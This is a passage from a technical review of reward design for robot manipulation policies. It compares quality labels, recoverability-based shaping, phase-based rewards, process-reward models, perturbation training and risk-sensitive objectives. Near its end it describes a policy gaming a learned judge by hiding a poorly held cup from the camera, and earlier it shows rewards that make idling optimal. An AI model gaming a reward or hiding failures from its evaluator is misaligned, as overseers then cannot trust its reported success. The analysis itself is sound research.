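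The policy then improves on the demonstrations in a loop. In each round, it makes 300 attempts with label 3 requested. The researchers discard the failures and label each success by the quality it actually achieved, then recompute the four groups over all the data and retrain the policy from scratch. As better attempts accumulate, label 3 represents higher quality. Slow or rough successes stay in the data and still teach the policy how to complete the task.

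On Square, a simulated task in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg, the first policy took 194 steps on average with label 3 and 308 with label 0. After five rounds of new data, the policy took 120 steps and succeeded on 82% of attempts.

Requesting the most extreme quality reduced success. In separate runs on the same task, splitting the data into four groups led to 70% success in 139 steps, while splitting it into 32 groups led to 28% success in 112 steps. With 32 groups, the top label covers only about 3% of the data, so the drop may come from having too few examples as well as from the higher speed.

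Kang and colleagues compared their method with two reinforcement learning methods that also start from an imitation policy. DSRL learns which random noise to feed into that policy, and EXPO learns small edits to its actions. Both received a reward of 1 for success plus a weighted quality reward. The table shows EXPO's results on Square as the quality weight increases.

| Quality weight | Success with speed reward | Steps to success | Success with smoothness reward | Roughness |
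|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 162 | 96% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 90% | 164 | 94% | 0.143 |
| 4 | 96% | 163 | 79% | 0.157 |
| 16 | 97% | 164 | 68% | 0.163 |

Roughness is the average squared change between successive actions, divided by the average squared size of an action. Kang and colleagues call it action jerk, but each action is a change in position, so it is closer to a measure of acceleration. Their own policy reached 80% success with a roughness of 0.0085, about one-eighteenth that of EXPO with the weight of 4 used in their main comparison.

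The comparison is less one-sided for speed. EXPO was slower than the label-based policy but succeeded on 96% of attempts, compared with 82%. If failed attempts run to the 400-step limit, EXPO completes about 6.7 tasks per minute and the label-based policy about 5.8.

### Why the quality rewards did so little

Kang and colleagues suggest that these reinforcement learning methods were developed for a success signal and make poor use of a reward for a new kind of quality. The speed results are consistent with this, since even a speed-reward weight of 16 did not change EXPO's time. But EXPO's discount factor already favoured quick successes without a speed reward.

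Both methods also keep the original imitation policy frozen, which limits how far the behaviour can change. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters. When they made 1,800 attempts per run with the first label-based policy, without retraining it, the smoothest success had a roughness of 0.0171. After five rounds of retraining, the median roughness was 0.0098. A reinforcement learning method that could change the whole policy would be a fairer comparison.

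Their explanation fits the smoothness results less well. If EXPO had merely ignored the quality reward, its roughness would have stayed the same, but it rose as the weight increased. The formula for the reward suggests another cause. On Square, each step earned

−(*e* + 0.253) ÷ 240

where *e* is how far the change in action exceeded the typical change in the demonstrations, as a fraction of that typical change and limited to between −1 and 5. A motionless arm has an *e* of −1 and so earns about +0.003 per step. With a weight of 4, standing still for 400 steps earns about 5 before discounting, while completing the task earns 1 and ends the episode. Success fell from 96% to 68% as the weight rose, which is what one would expect if this reward drew the policy away from the task.

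Unlike the roughness measure, the reward penalized changes between actions without dividing by the size of the actions, so an arm making tiny, shaky movements could earn a high reward and still get a poor roughness score.

Rewards for low effort show a similar pattern. On a task called Pick Book, Kang and colleagues rewarded a short joint path, the total distance that the joints turn. The typical demonstration took 71 steps at 0.137 radians per step, or about 10 radians in all. The reward compared each step with this typical movement, so an arm moving at half the usual rate earned a bonus at every step. Over 400 steps, it would earn about 11 before discounting, yet turn its joints by 27 radians. EXPO succeeded on only 4.3% of attempts, and its successes averaged 29 radians, while the label-based policy succeeded on 38% with an average of 4.6 radians.

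These calculations show that the best policy under the smoothness and effort rewards was not the one the researchers wanted, but proving that EXPO learned to dawdle would require the recordings. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes poor use of quality rewards in general. Labelling avoids this problem because it keeps only successful attempts, so a policy can't gain a high label by standing still. *SmoothVLA* avoids it by multiplying its smoothness term by success.

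### When quality and reliability go together

Kang and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm that carried a tray of wine glasses. Human operators had succeeded on only 50 of 382 attempts by remote control. The quality score was the average tilt of the tray, which fell from 3.8° under ordinary imitation to 2.8°. Success rose from 30.7% to 42.0% over the rounds of training. Tilt is close to a physical margin, because a glass falls once the tray tilts far enough.

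In a second task, the arm grasped cans from a moving conveyor belt. Its average speed rose from 189 to 258 mm/s, and it grasped 13.0 of the 20 cans that arrived each minute, compared with 8.2 under ordinary imitation. Speed helps in this task because a slow arm misses cans. A policy trained only on the fastest 20% of successes fell from 8.3 to 6.3 cans per minute over the same rounds, so keeping the slower successes in the data seems to have helped.

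Other labels have produced smaller gains. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, labelled demonstrations by how consistently they progressed towards the goal. They used the labels in an early stage of training, then fine-tuned three VLAs on 24 simulated tasks. Labelling raised success in six of nine comparisons with ordinary imitation, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. On a real robot, the labelled policy succeeded on 32.5% of 240 attempts and the ordinary one on 31.7%, a difference of two attempts.

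Yan and colleagues warn that their labels may undervalue preparation and recovery, because neither produces much immediate progress. A demonstration in which the operator stops to tighten a loose grip on a cup would get a lower label than one in which the operator carries on and happens not to drop it.

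## Scoring an execution while it unfolds

Smoothness and time terms reflect a slipping cup only through side effects such as a jolt or a delay. A more direct approach estimates the policy's chance of success from each moment of an attempt. These estimates show how close the attempt came to failing. Whether a reward based on them favours robust successes depends on how the designer combines them.

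### Measuring recoverability

Recoverability is the probability that the current policy still succeeds from a given state. It also depends on the time left, since catching the cup doesn't help if the episode ends before the cup reaches the shelf. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) counts only successes within the next *k* steps.

A simulator can measure recoverability by saving the state at the moment of the slip, restoring it many times, letting the policy continue each time and counting the successes. Chen and colleagues ran 16 to 32 continuations from each state they examined. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) similarly uses repeated rollouts to compute reward targets for language agents.

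The estimates are rough. If the true recoverability is 0.5, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125, and one from 32 has 0.09. They also take a lot of computation, because checking 40 states of a single attempt with 32 continuations each requires 1,280 extra runs. The method is impossible on a real robot, since nobody can put a cup back in mid-slip with the same speed and grip.

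The alternative is to train a model to predict recoverability. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting, recoverability equals value, so the critic in PPO already estimates it. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate vision-language model, eVTA₀, to predict it. The model takes a description of the task and the most recent camera images, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

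The only labels are the final outcomes of the policy's own attempts. At the last step of an attempt, the training target is the outcome. At every earlier step, the target is the prediction for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of the model, so information about outcomes spreads backwards. If cups that slide past a certain point hit the floor 7 times in 10, the predicted chance of success at that point settles near 0.3, and earlier predictions then adjust to match. Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, this procedure recovers the true success probability given everything observed so far.

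### Paying for changes in recoverability

A natural reward would pay the policy whenever recoverability rises and charge it whenever recoverability falls. Suppose a steady placement and a late catch have these recoverabilities at four moments:

steady placement: 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0

late catch: 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 1.0

The changes in the steady placement are +0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, and those in the late catch are +0.3, −0.6 and +0.8. Both sets add up to 0.5. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals the last value minus the first. This is called a telescoping sum.

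The last recoverability value is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, so the total is the pass-or-fail reward minus the starting recoverability. Every attempt in a GRPO group starts from the same state, so the subtraction lowers every total by the same amount and doesn't change the advantages. A designer could therefore estimate recoverability at every step and still get the same training signal as from the pass-or-fail reward alone.

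This is a special case of potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a score for each state, called the potential and written Φ, and adds to the reward at every step

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 0 once the episode has ended, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(starting state), whatever the policy does in between. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Designers value this property as a safeguard. A badly chosen potential can slow learning down, but it cannot make hovering in front of the shelf the best strategy. For the same reason, it cannot make a robust success worth more than a fragile one.

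Shaping can still help a policy learn, because it changes when the reward arrives. A method that uses a separate reward for each step would give the slip −0.6 and the catch +0.8, instead of giving both the same credit. Wu and colleagues also prove that the current recoverability equals the expected recoverability at the next step, averaged over the actions the policy might take. So if recoverability rises on average after a particular action, that action is better than the policy's average choice in that state. The advantage measures this difference, which is why the changes in recoverability are useful for improving the policy even though their total adds no new information.

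### Charging extra for drops

To favour the steady placement, the reward has to treat rises and falls differently. One option is to charge an additional half of every drop:

reward = sum of all changes − 0.5 × sum of all drops

The steady placement still receives 0.5. The late catch receives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 because recoverability drops by 0.6 along the way. If an arm saves 98 of 100 slips, a slip lowers recoverability only from about 1 to 0.98, and the penalty is 0.01. The penalty can therefore be used to distinguish a practised recovery from a lucky catch.

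This reward is no longer potential-based shaping, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy succeeds on 97% of attempts, with drops that total 0.3 on average, and another succeeds on 90%, with drops that total 0.1. Without the starting value, which is the same for both, the first scores 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82 and the second scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The designer would be giving up seven successes in every hundred attempts for smaller drops. That might be sensible, but only with evidence that the drops predict failures in harsher conditions.

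Recoverability can also drop because of bad luck. If someone bumps the table and recoverability moves from 0.9 to either 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability, the average penalty is 0.025, however well the arm behaves. The penalty helps if the arm can reduce its exposure to bumps, for example by taking the wide route past the vase. Otherwise it only adds noise to training.

Errors in the estimates have the same effect. Suppose the true recoverability stays at 0.9 and the program estimates it from 16 continuations at a time. The estimates still vary, so if the program deducts half of every apparent drop, the penalty averages about 0.02 per comparison. Over 25 comparisons, the penalties would total about 0.5 even though the arm made no mistakes.

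The penalty can even teach the policy not to recover. For example, a GRPO group might contain six steady placements, one late catch, and one attempt that slips in the same way but fails. The failed attempt has recoverabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so its reward is −0.9. The advantages are +0.46 for the steady placements, −0.19 for the late catch and −2.58 for the failure. Under the plain reward, the late catch would have an advantage of +0.38. Because GRPO does not credit actions separately, the penalty makes the catch less likely along with the bad grip that made it necessary. Step-by-step credit avoids much of this problem because it can penalize the slip and reward the catch.

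### How DLS divides a task into phases

Chen and colleagues use recoverability to define where an attempt goes wrong, but they train on a substitute that takes less computation. Their method, DLS (Discover, Localize, Shape), starts with a VLA trained on 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The VLA then practises in 128 simultaneous copies of a digital twin, a simulation built to match the real robot, its cameras and its workspace.

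The researchers divide each task into phases by hand. Picking up a block and placing it on a coaster has four: reach, grasp, carry and place. A phase ends when the simulator's own data meet a condition, such as the gripper being within 1.5 cm of the block. Each phase has a weight, here 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.45, and the potential of a state is

potential = weights of completed phases + weight of current phase × fraction of it completed

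An arm halfway through the carry has a potential of 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.45. The credit for a whole attempt is the highest potential it reached.

If an attempt fails, the steps in the phases it completed receive that credit as their reward, and the steps in the phase where it got stuck receive 0. If it succeeds, every step receives

reward = 1 − 0.1 × (steps taken − 100) ÷ 300

Attempts can last up to 400 steps, or 40 seconds, so a success earns between 1.0 at 100 steps and 0.9 at 400. The method then converts each reward into a label, equal to twice the reward minus 1:

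| Attempt at the block task | Label in completed phases | Label in the phase where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 100 steps | +1.0 | none |
| Success in 400 steps | +0.8 | none |
| Failure halfway through placing | +0.55 | −1 |
| Failure halfway through the carry | −0.1 | −1 |
| Failure halfway through the grasp | −0.55 | −1 |

The VLAs in these experiments produce a movement by refining random noise in five steps. During practice, the program adds more randomness to the refinement. A positive label moves the policy towards the random variation used in that attempt, and a negative label moves it away. A second training term keeps the policy close to the real demonstrations. The method doesn't need a critic or comparisons between attempts in a group.

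Chen and colleagues credit completed phases to preserve what the policy did well, but the label is negative whenever the credit is below 0.5. If an attempt fails halfway through the grasp, training therefore discourages the reach too, even though the reach was correct.

The formula for successes depends only on duration, so although Chen and colleagues say that the method distinguishes "clean" successes from inefficient ones, it only distinguishes fast successes from slow ones. A near miss with a vase does not lower the reward, and a slip and catch that takes 15 extra steps lowers it by 0.005. The slip does not reduce the credit from the potential, because that credit depends on the highest value reached, which a temporary drop does not change.

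### What the phases contribute

Chen and colleagues replaced the phase-based labels with simpler signals to see which part of the design mattered. One penalized slow successes without dividing the task into phases. Another measured progress by the straight-line distance to the goal. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar conditions, averaged over three training runs.

| Training signal | Pick and place | Sweep | Plug in a connector |
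|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for extra steps | 60.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Distance to the goal | 66.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| DLS phases | 80.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

In a separate simulation comparison, training with pass-or-fail labels and the same update rule made success rise more slowly and level off lower on all three tasks. In a related test, a version that gave credit only for reaching the final goal scored 67.7%, compared with 79.4% for the full method.

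The comparison with the step penalty is the most informative because both signals grade successes by duration, and episodes were about equally long under both. The extra 13 to 20 points must therefore come mainly from how DLS grades failures. As with the patrol robot trained on STL scores, most of the benefit comes from feedback on which failures were closer to success and where they went wrong. These results support giving detailed feedback on failures but provide little evidence that distinguishing between successes helps.

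The researchers also tested whether the phases could be used to locate the point at which an attempt becomes hard to save. They took 192 failed attempts, estimated recoverability along each one with simulator resets, and marked the first state where it fell below 0.5. They compared the phase containing that state with the phase each training signal identified. DLS identified the right phase in 78.1% of attempts, against 46.4% for distance to the goal and 41.2% for the step penalty. Both alternatives did worse than always guessing the most common phase, which would have been right 52.1% of the time. The point DLS identified was typically 19 steps, or about 2 seconds, from the marked state.

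Phases work as a substitute because the policy rarely undoes one it has completed. A completed phase stayed completed in 96.4% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the pushing stage of the sweeping task, where the robot doesn't hold the object it moves. The substitute is weakest when an arm grasps an object and then drops it, the kind of event that separates the late catch from the steady placement.

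One measurement suggests that training made the policy better at recovering when an attempt starts to go wrong. After DLS, failed attempts crossed the 0.5 threshold 31 steps later than before. Recoverability rose by 21.3 percentage points in states near the threshold, but by only 3.8 points in states far beyond it. A policy that can succeed from more of the states around its usual path can absorb larger disturbances, so recoverability is closer to a measure of reliability margin than success rate is. Chen and colleagues don't report the same measurement for PPO, so it is unclear whether the phases caused the improvement or any successful reinforcement learning would have produced it.

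Success depended more on the order and number of the hand-made phases than on their exact weights. Changing the weights by up to 50% lowered simulated success only from 79.4% to 74.8%, but merging the phases into two lowered it to 71.0%, and reversing their order lowered it to 63.3%. When the researchers gave the digital twin badly wrong object sizes and friction, 82.6% of attempts kept the same labels and success fell to 71.9%. According to the paper, adding a task takes about 35 lines of code and two hours of work.

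### Results on a real arm

Chen and colleagues tested two VLAs, π₀.₅ and π₀, on a real robot arm. Each policy attempted each of the three tasks 30 times in familiar conditions and 30 times in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conditions had a different tablecloth and background, dim light from one side, and random object positions. GRPO and PPO used a pass-or-fail reward.

| Training | π₀.₅, familiar | π₀.₅, unfamiliar | π₀, familiar | π₀, unfamiliar |
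|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 41.1% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| GRPO | 74.4% | 64.4% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| PPO | 81.1% | 67.8% | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| DLS | 84.4% | 72.2% | 78.9% | 71.1% |

For π₀.₅ in unfamiliar conditions, DLS succeeded in 72.2% of attempts and PPO in 67.8%, a difference of four successes in 90 attempts. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, at 62.2–80.4% for DLS and 57.6–76.5% for PPO. Across both models, DLS succeeded in 129 of 180 attempts and PPO in 120 of 180, a difference that could easily arise by chance. PPO with a plain reward had already raised each model's success rate by about 26 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from practising in simulation.

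DLS also differs from PPO in how it updates the policy. To separate the effect of the phase-based potential from that of the update method, the researchers gave PPO the potential as a shaping reward and kept everything else the same. PPO's success rate in unfamiliar conditions rose from 67.8% to 70.0%, closing about half of the gap with DLS. In theory, shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so any improvement would have to come from better learning. But the increase amounts to only two more successes in 90 attempts and may be due to chance.

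The unfamiliar conditions changed what the robot saw and where objects started. Nobody pushed the arm or altered the friction during the attempts, so the results don't show how much physical disturbance the policies could withstand.

### Sereact's Process-Reward Operator

Sereact, a company in Stuttgart that builds AI for warehouse robots, scores executions with a model called the Process-Reward Operator (PRO). PRO includes an explicit term for risk, unlike the success reward in DLS. Aida and colleagues describe the version in the company's Cortex 2.0 system. They train it on recordings from working robots, using measurements such as forces, vacuum pressure and contacts as supervision.

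PRO makes three estimates about a short stretch of movement. Progress is the predicted value at the end minus the value at the start. Risk is the probability of a failure event along the way, and completion is the probability that the movement leads to success. The combined score is

score = progress − λ × risk + β × completion

where λ and β are weights. The risk estimate is meant to penalize fast contact, squashing, knocks against edges and scraping, even if the item still reaches its destination.

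Cortex 2.0 applies this score to predicted movements rather than executed ones. A second network, called a world model, generates several possible futures from the current camera view. PRO scores each one, and the policy then acts with the highest-scoring future as an additional input. During training, the policy also receives a label for whether that future scored well above the average for all the generated futures. After training, the label is always set to positive, as in the method of Amin and colleagues.

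All the candidates start from the same moment, so subtracting the starting value in the progress term doesn't affect their ranking, and they differ in progress only because of where their imagined movements end. The risk term is meant to penalize a dangerous path that ends well. Suppose two candidates both have a progress of 0.3 and a completion probability of 0.9, but one has a risk of 0.05 and the other 0.4. If completion probability and risk are both weighted by 0.5, the safer candidate scores 0.725 and the riskier one 0.55.

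How well this works depends on the values of the two weights and the rule for turning force or vacuum readings into a risk label, and Aida and colleagues report neither. If the label marks only visible damage or a dropped item, the risk term won't penalize the arm that passes 1 millimetre from the vase. If the label marks every hard contact, the term may penalize firm pressure that some tasks require.

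In tests on four warehouse tasks, Cortex 2.0 scored 95% to 98% without human help. The strongest competing model scored 40% to 70% and needed help on every task. Each system had only 10 to 16 trials per task, although some trials contained many separate picks. The researchers didn't test Cortex 2.0 without PRO, and the system had also learned from about 10 million recorded warehouse episodes, so its lead could have several causes.

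A test with different numbers of candidate futures provides better evidence about the ranking. With one candidate, PRO has nothing to rank, and Cortex 2.0 scored 0.962. With 30 candidates, Cortex 2.0 scored 0.996, which cut its shortfall from a perfect score from 3.8% to 0.4%. However, the time per step rose from 0.31 to 9.2 seconds, and the main tests used only two candidates. The high score with one candidate suggests that most of the system's lead comes from something other than ranking.

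An earlier version, Cortex 1.6, used PRO directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. Air Street Press' *Learning from execution* says that this version reinforces attempts that succeed with margin and discourages ones that depend on late or unstable corrections. It compares three systems on live warehouse work:

| System | Training signal | Recovery after a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | imitation only | about 45% |
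| Cortex 1.5 | pass-or-fail, with corrections started by people | about 65% |
| Cortex 1.6 | PRO | about 80% |

The essay also reports that robots made 30–50% fewer retries after training with PRO, and learned about twice as fast as with Cortex 1.5. If accurate, these results would be among the most relevant for commercial robots, because they concern behaviour during an attempt as well as its outcome.

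These figures are hard to rely on, however. Air Street Press belongs to Air Street Capital, an investor in Sereact according to the company's own press release, which appears as MassRobotics' *Cortex 2*. The essay gives no number of attempts, success rates, confidence intervals or reward formula, and Aida and colleagues don't repeat its figures in the Cortex 2.0 paper. The essay also doesn't show that the three systems differed only in their training signal.

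The recovery rate also counts only attempts in which something has already gone wrong. If a better policy avoids the first failures that are hardest to recover from, its recovery rate rises even though it has become no better at recovering. Reporting the number of first failures and recoveries per thousand attempts would let readers distinguish the two kinds of improvement.

Sereact also says that about one in 53,000 picks needs remote human help. This figure measures the whole product, and a pick that succeeds on the fourth try presumably counts the same as one that succeeds immediately.

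### Rewards from models that watch the robot

PRO needs data from a company's own fleet, and DLS needs a simulator and hand-written phases. Other researchers train general models to score any task from camera images and a written instruction. Many of these models estimate progress, or how much of the task the robot has completed, rather than the probability that it will succeed.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. For an expert demonstration with *T* frames, the progress label at frame *t* is *t* ÷ *T*, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3. If the operator nearly drops the cup at frame 50 and catches it at frame 55, the labels still rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.55. This trains the model to score a near-failure in a successful recording as ordinary progress.

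Two additions to the training partly compensate. The model trains on pairs of recordings and learns to predict which shows the better attempt, so it can learn from failures that have no progress labels. Liang and colleagues also play parts of successful recordings backwards and label them with falling progress. A cup that slips downwards may look somewhat like a reversed lift, so the model could predict falling progress. But each pair consists of either a success and a failure, two attempts with different final progress, recordings of two different tasks, or a recording and its rewound version. A steady success and a fragile success at the same task both end with a progress of 1, so the model never learns to rank the steady one higher.

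In experiments, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. This is a large benefit for teaching robots new tasks, but the comparison covers success rates, not margins.

The eVTA₀ model of Wu and colleagues fits the problem better because it learns from failures and estimates the chance of success instead of elapsed progress. If slips often lead to drops, its estimate should fall during a slip. On the LIBERO benchmark, training with its predictions raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points over the initial policy.

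A success-probability model becomes outdated as the policy improves. If it was trained on the attempts of a clumsy arm, it will still predict near-certain failure after every slip, even once the arm has learned to catch the cup. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain eVTA₀ on new attempts during reinforcement learning. On real robots, this raised success over the initial policies by 20 to 26 points overall and by 35 to 36 points in unfamiliar conditions, where it also did 15 to 20 points better than training with a fixed reward model. The predictions are not exact probabilities, because the researchers give some failed attempts a final target between 0 and 1 to learn more from them.

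Their reward at each step is the predicted success probability minus 1. They subtract 1 so that the policy can't earn more by taking longer. The reward depends on the level of the prediction rather than its change, so it doesn't telescope. In the earlier example, the steady placement earns −0.9 over the four moments and the late catch earns −1.5. This reward therefore favours the steadier attempt, although the researchers designed it for another purpose.

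It can also penalize a quick failure less than a slow success if failure ends the episode. An arm that spends 50 steps working the cup free with a success probability of 0.6 loses 20, whereas an arm that immediately knocks the cup to the floor loses about 1. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a large penalty for failure, like the constant *C* in the reward of Amin and colleagues, or let failed episodes run to the time limit.

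Policies can also exploit a learned judge's mistakes. *SOLE-R1*, which introduces another model of this kind, warns that even strong vision-language models often fail as judges when they see only part of the scene or encounter unfamiliar situations.

The form of the reward affects how much an arm can gain from such an error. Suppose the arm learns to hide a badly held cup behind its own wrist, and the model then predicts a success probability of 0.95 instead of the true 0.4. If the reward is based on the level of the prediction, the arm gains an extra 0.55 for every step that the cup stays hidden, or 55 over 100 steps. If the reward is based on changes in the prediction, the arm gains the extra 0.55 once and loses it when the cup comes back into view. If the cup never reappears, the arm still loses the gain at the end of the episode, provided that a reliable check of the outcome replaces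 the model's last prediction. If the same model also decides whether the attempt succeeded, the arm can keep the gain. An extra penalty for drops in the predicted probability would strengthen the incentive to keep the cup hidden, because the model's correction would be penalized as a sudden loss of recoverability.

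## Rewarding success that survives disturbance

Recoverability depends on the conditions in which the policy continues, so a high value in a quiet laboratory doesn't show that an execution could absorb a push. A more direct test is to disturb the robot and see whether it still succeeds. Researchers call a deliberate disturbance of this kind a perturbation. It might be a tug on the arm, noise in the camera image, a more slippery cup or a different starting position. If a simulator repeats an attempt *K* times with a new random perturbation each time, then

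perturbed success = number of repeats that succeed ÷ *K*

The standard error of this estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *K*), where *p* is the true success rate under perturbation. With 16 repeats, the error is 0.10 at a true rate of 0.80 and about 0.05 at 0.95. An attempt with a true rate of 0.80 scores at least as high as one with a true rate of 0.95 about 14% of the time. Cutting the error at 0.80 to 0.02 would take 400 repeats. Even with 16 repeats, a group of eight attempts needs 128 extra runs, or 17 times as much simulation in total.

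The size of the perturbation matters too, because all attempts get the same score if the tug is so weak that every attempt survives or so strong that none does. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates policies that control a simulated human body with 416 muscles, using five levels each of action noise, observation noise and changes in muscle force. For each type of perturbation, it plots the success rate against the level and calculates the area under the curve, scaled to a maximum of 100.

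This area mixes robustness with ordinary skill. A policy that succeeds 100%, 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time at five evenly spaced disturbance levels scores 71, and so does one that succeeds 71% of the time at every level. The first is better when disturbances are mild, as in a quiet laboratory, and the second when they are severe, as in a rough warehouse. Ou and colleagues use the score only to compare finished policies. A designer who used it as a reward would have to decide how much each level matters.

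### Replaying commands or letting the policy react

As with the slipping cup, the result depends on whether the simulator replays the recorded motor commands after the perturbation or lets the policy react. The policy gets credit for correcting errors only if it can react.

Letting the policy react to the perturbation makes it harder to score a single attempt. If the perturbation comes at the very start, the policy makes a fresh attempt, and the result doesn't measure the original one. Every attempt in a GRPO group then has the same true score. With a true success rate of 0.80 and 16 repeats, the estimates would still vary by about 0.10 by chance, and GRPO's normalization would turn this noise into advantages of around +1 and −1.

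To score a particular attempt, the simulator can estimate recoverability along its path, with a push added to each continuation. Many of those pushes cause a collision if the arm passed 1 millimetre from the vase, but few do if it passed 10 centimetres away, so the score now reflects the path the attempt took.

If the program trains on the original attempt alone, the policy learns to stay in states from which its current corrections work. It doesn't learn better corrections, because those happen in the repeats. To improve the corrections, the program has to train on the repeats as well.

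### Disturbing the training attempts

A simpler method is to perturb the training attempts themselves and keep the 1-or-0 reward. If each attempt receives one random push at a random moment, the expected reward equals the average success rate of undisturbed attempts when they are repeated with such pushes, so both methods have the same best policy. The 136 runs needed to score one group with repeats could instead form 17 groups of eight pushed attempts. Every run would then help the policy learn both good routes and good corrections, and the pushes would produce the failures that GRPO needs for comparison. For a designer with a simulator, this seems a better use of computation than a margin reward based on repeats.

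Domain randomization applies the same idea to the simulator's settings. It varies friction, mass, lighting or camera position between attempts, so the policy has to succeed across the whole range. This works best if the policy can sense which conditions it faces. Suppose a paper cup collapses under a grip of 8 newtons and a glass slips under anything less than 12. No single grip force works for both, so a policy that can't tell paper from glass will fail on one of them however long it trains.

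An ordinary success reward averages over conditions, so a policy can score well despite failing in rare ones. For example, suppose there are 100 equally common conditions. One policy succeeds on 99% of attempts in 98 of them and always fails in the other two, so its average is about 97%. Another policy succeeds on 90% of attempts in every condition, but its average is lower.

Adversarial training goes to the opposite extreme and prepares the policy for the worst case. A second agent chooses the disturbances and earns a reward when the policy fails. This would favour the policy with the uniform 90%. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues point out in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that the method needs specialized algorithms and a trained adversary. The designer must also limit the adversary's strength, because if the adversary can push harder than any grip can withstand, every attempt fails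 and the policy learns nothing.

Random perturbations can waste practice on states where recovery is trivial or impossible. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects more useful states for a policy that learns by imitation. A separate exploring policy takes control for short stretches that add up to 150 of the 500 steps in a full episode, and the main policy takes over after each stretch. The exploring policy gets a bonus for reaching states that the robot's learned world model predicts poorly but that the main policy should be able to recover from. The main policy gets no reward for exploring, and it alone controls the robot after training. The paper reports better robustness and better imitation.

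### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

A designer can also leave the conditions alone and change what training maximizes. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, reviews several such objectives. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

CVaR = (1 ÷ τ) × integral of the return's quantiles from 0 to τ

With τ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. In the example with 100 conditions, averaging success rates over the worst 10 gives the uneven policy 79% and the uniform one 90%. Averaging over the worst 50 gives the uneven policy 95% and the uniform one 90%. The preference switches from the uniform policy to the uneven one at 22 conditions.

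CVaR does little if the designer applies it directly to a pass-or-fail reward. For a policy with success probability *p*,

CVaR = 1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ τ, or 0 if the failure rate exceeds τ

The CVaR of a binary success reward depends only on the success probability *p*, so it doesn't reward robust successes more than fragile ones. It also gives no learning signal while failures are common. With τ = 0.1, policies that succeed 20% and 85% of the time both score 0. CVaR becomes useful when the return is graded, or when the designer applies it to success rates across different conditions.

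Another objective is the probability that the return reaches a threshold. Suppose the return is the smallest clearance from the vase, in centimetres. Policy A clears the vase by 10 cm on nine attempts out of ten and by 0.5 cm on the tenth. Policy B clears it by 6 cm on half its attempts and by 4 cm on the rest.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average clearance | 9.05 cm | 5 cm |
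| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.5 cm | 4 cm |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 5.25 cm | 4 cm |
| Probability of at least 3 cm | 90% | 100% |
| Probability of at least 5 cm | 90% | 50% |

The ranking depends on τ and on the threshold, so the designer needs to know what clearance the robot will require in use. If the target is 3 cm, the threshold objective also gives a clearance of 2.9 cm the same score as a collision, whereas CVaR reflects how bad the worst outcomes are.

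Neither objective creates disturbances. In the quiet laboratory, the narrow route almost never leads to a collision, so a CVaR computed over success and failure includes almost no failures.

### Reaching a target within a budget

The return is known only at the end, which seems to make a threshold awkward for standard algorithms. Farhi handles this by adding the amount still needed to the state. If the target is 10 points and the agent has earned 4, its state includes the number 6. When rewards can't be negative, the agent receives a 1 once this number reaches zero and nothing otherwise. This makes reaching the threshold an ordinary pass-or-fail task that Q-learning or a neural-network version of it can solve.

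The paper's main example is a driver who wants to reach a destination within a time budget. Suppose a steady route always takes 18 minutes, and a variable route takes 12 minutes with probability 0.6 and 25 minutes otherwise. The variable route is faster on average, at 17.2 minutes. With a budget of 20 minutes, the steady route is always on time and the variable one only 60% of the time. With a budget of 15 minutes, the steady route is always late, so the variable route is the better choice. As with Russo's very high pass marks, a strict threshold can favour a policy that depends on luck.

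Farhi trained a Q-learning agent on a 5-by-5 grid of junctions. Each link had an average travel time of 1 to 5 units, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5. From the corner opposite the destination, the probability of arriving in time was below 0.5 for time budgets up to 20 units and close to 1 from about 23. At the central junction, the agent went down when less than about 17 units remained and right when more remained. Farhi explains this as a switch from a shorter, riskier route to a longer, more reliable one.

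That explanation may be too generous. Arrival was already nearly certain from a junction further away with a budget of 18, so both directions may have been almost equally reliable from the centre with a budget of 17. The experiments also don't include a driver who minimizes average travel time, so they don't measure how much reliability the new objective adds. For larger grids, the paper reports training times, which rose from 44 minutes on a 10-by-10 grid to over 16 hours on a 60-by-60 grid.

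The listed discount factor of 0.99 also favours routes with fewer moves. A route with two extra moves must be about 2% more likely to arrive on time for the agent to prefer it.

### Keeping safe options open

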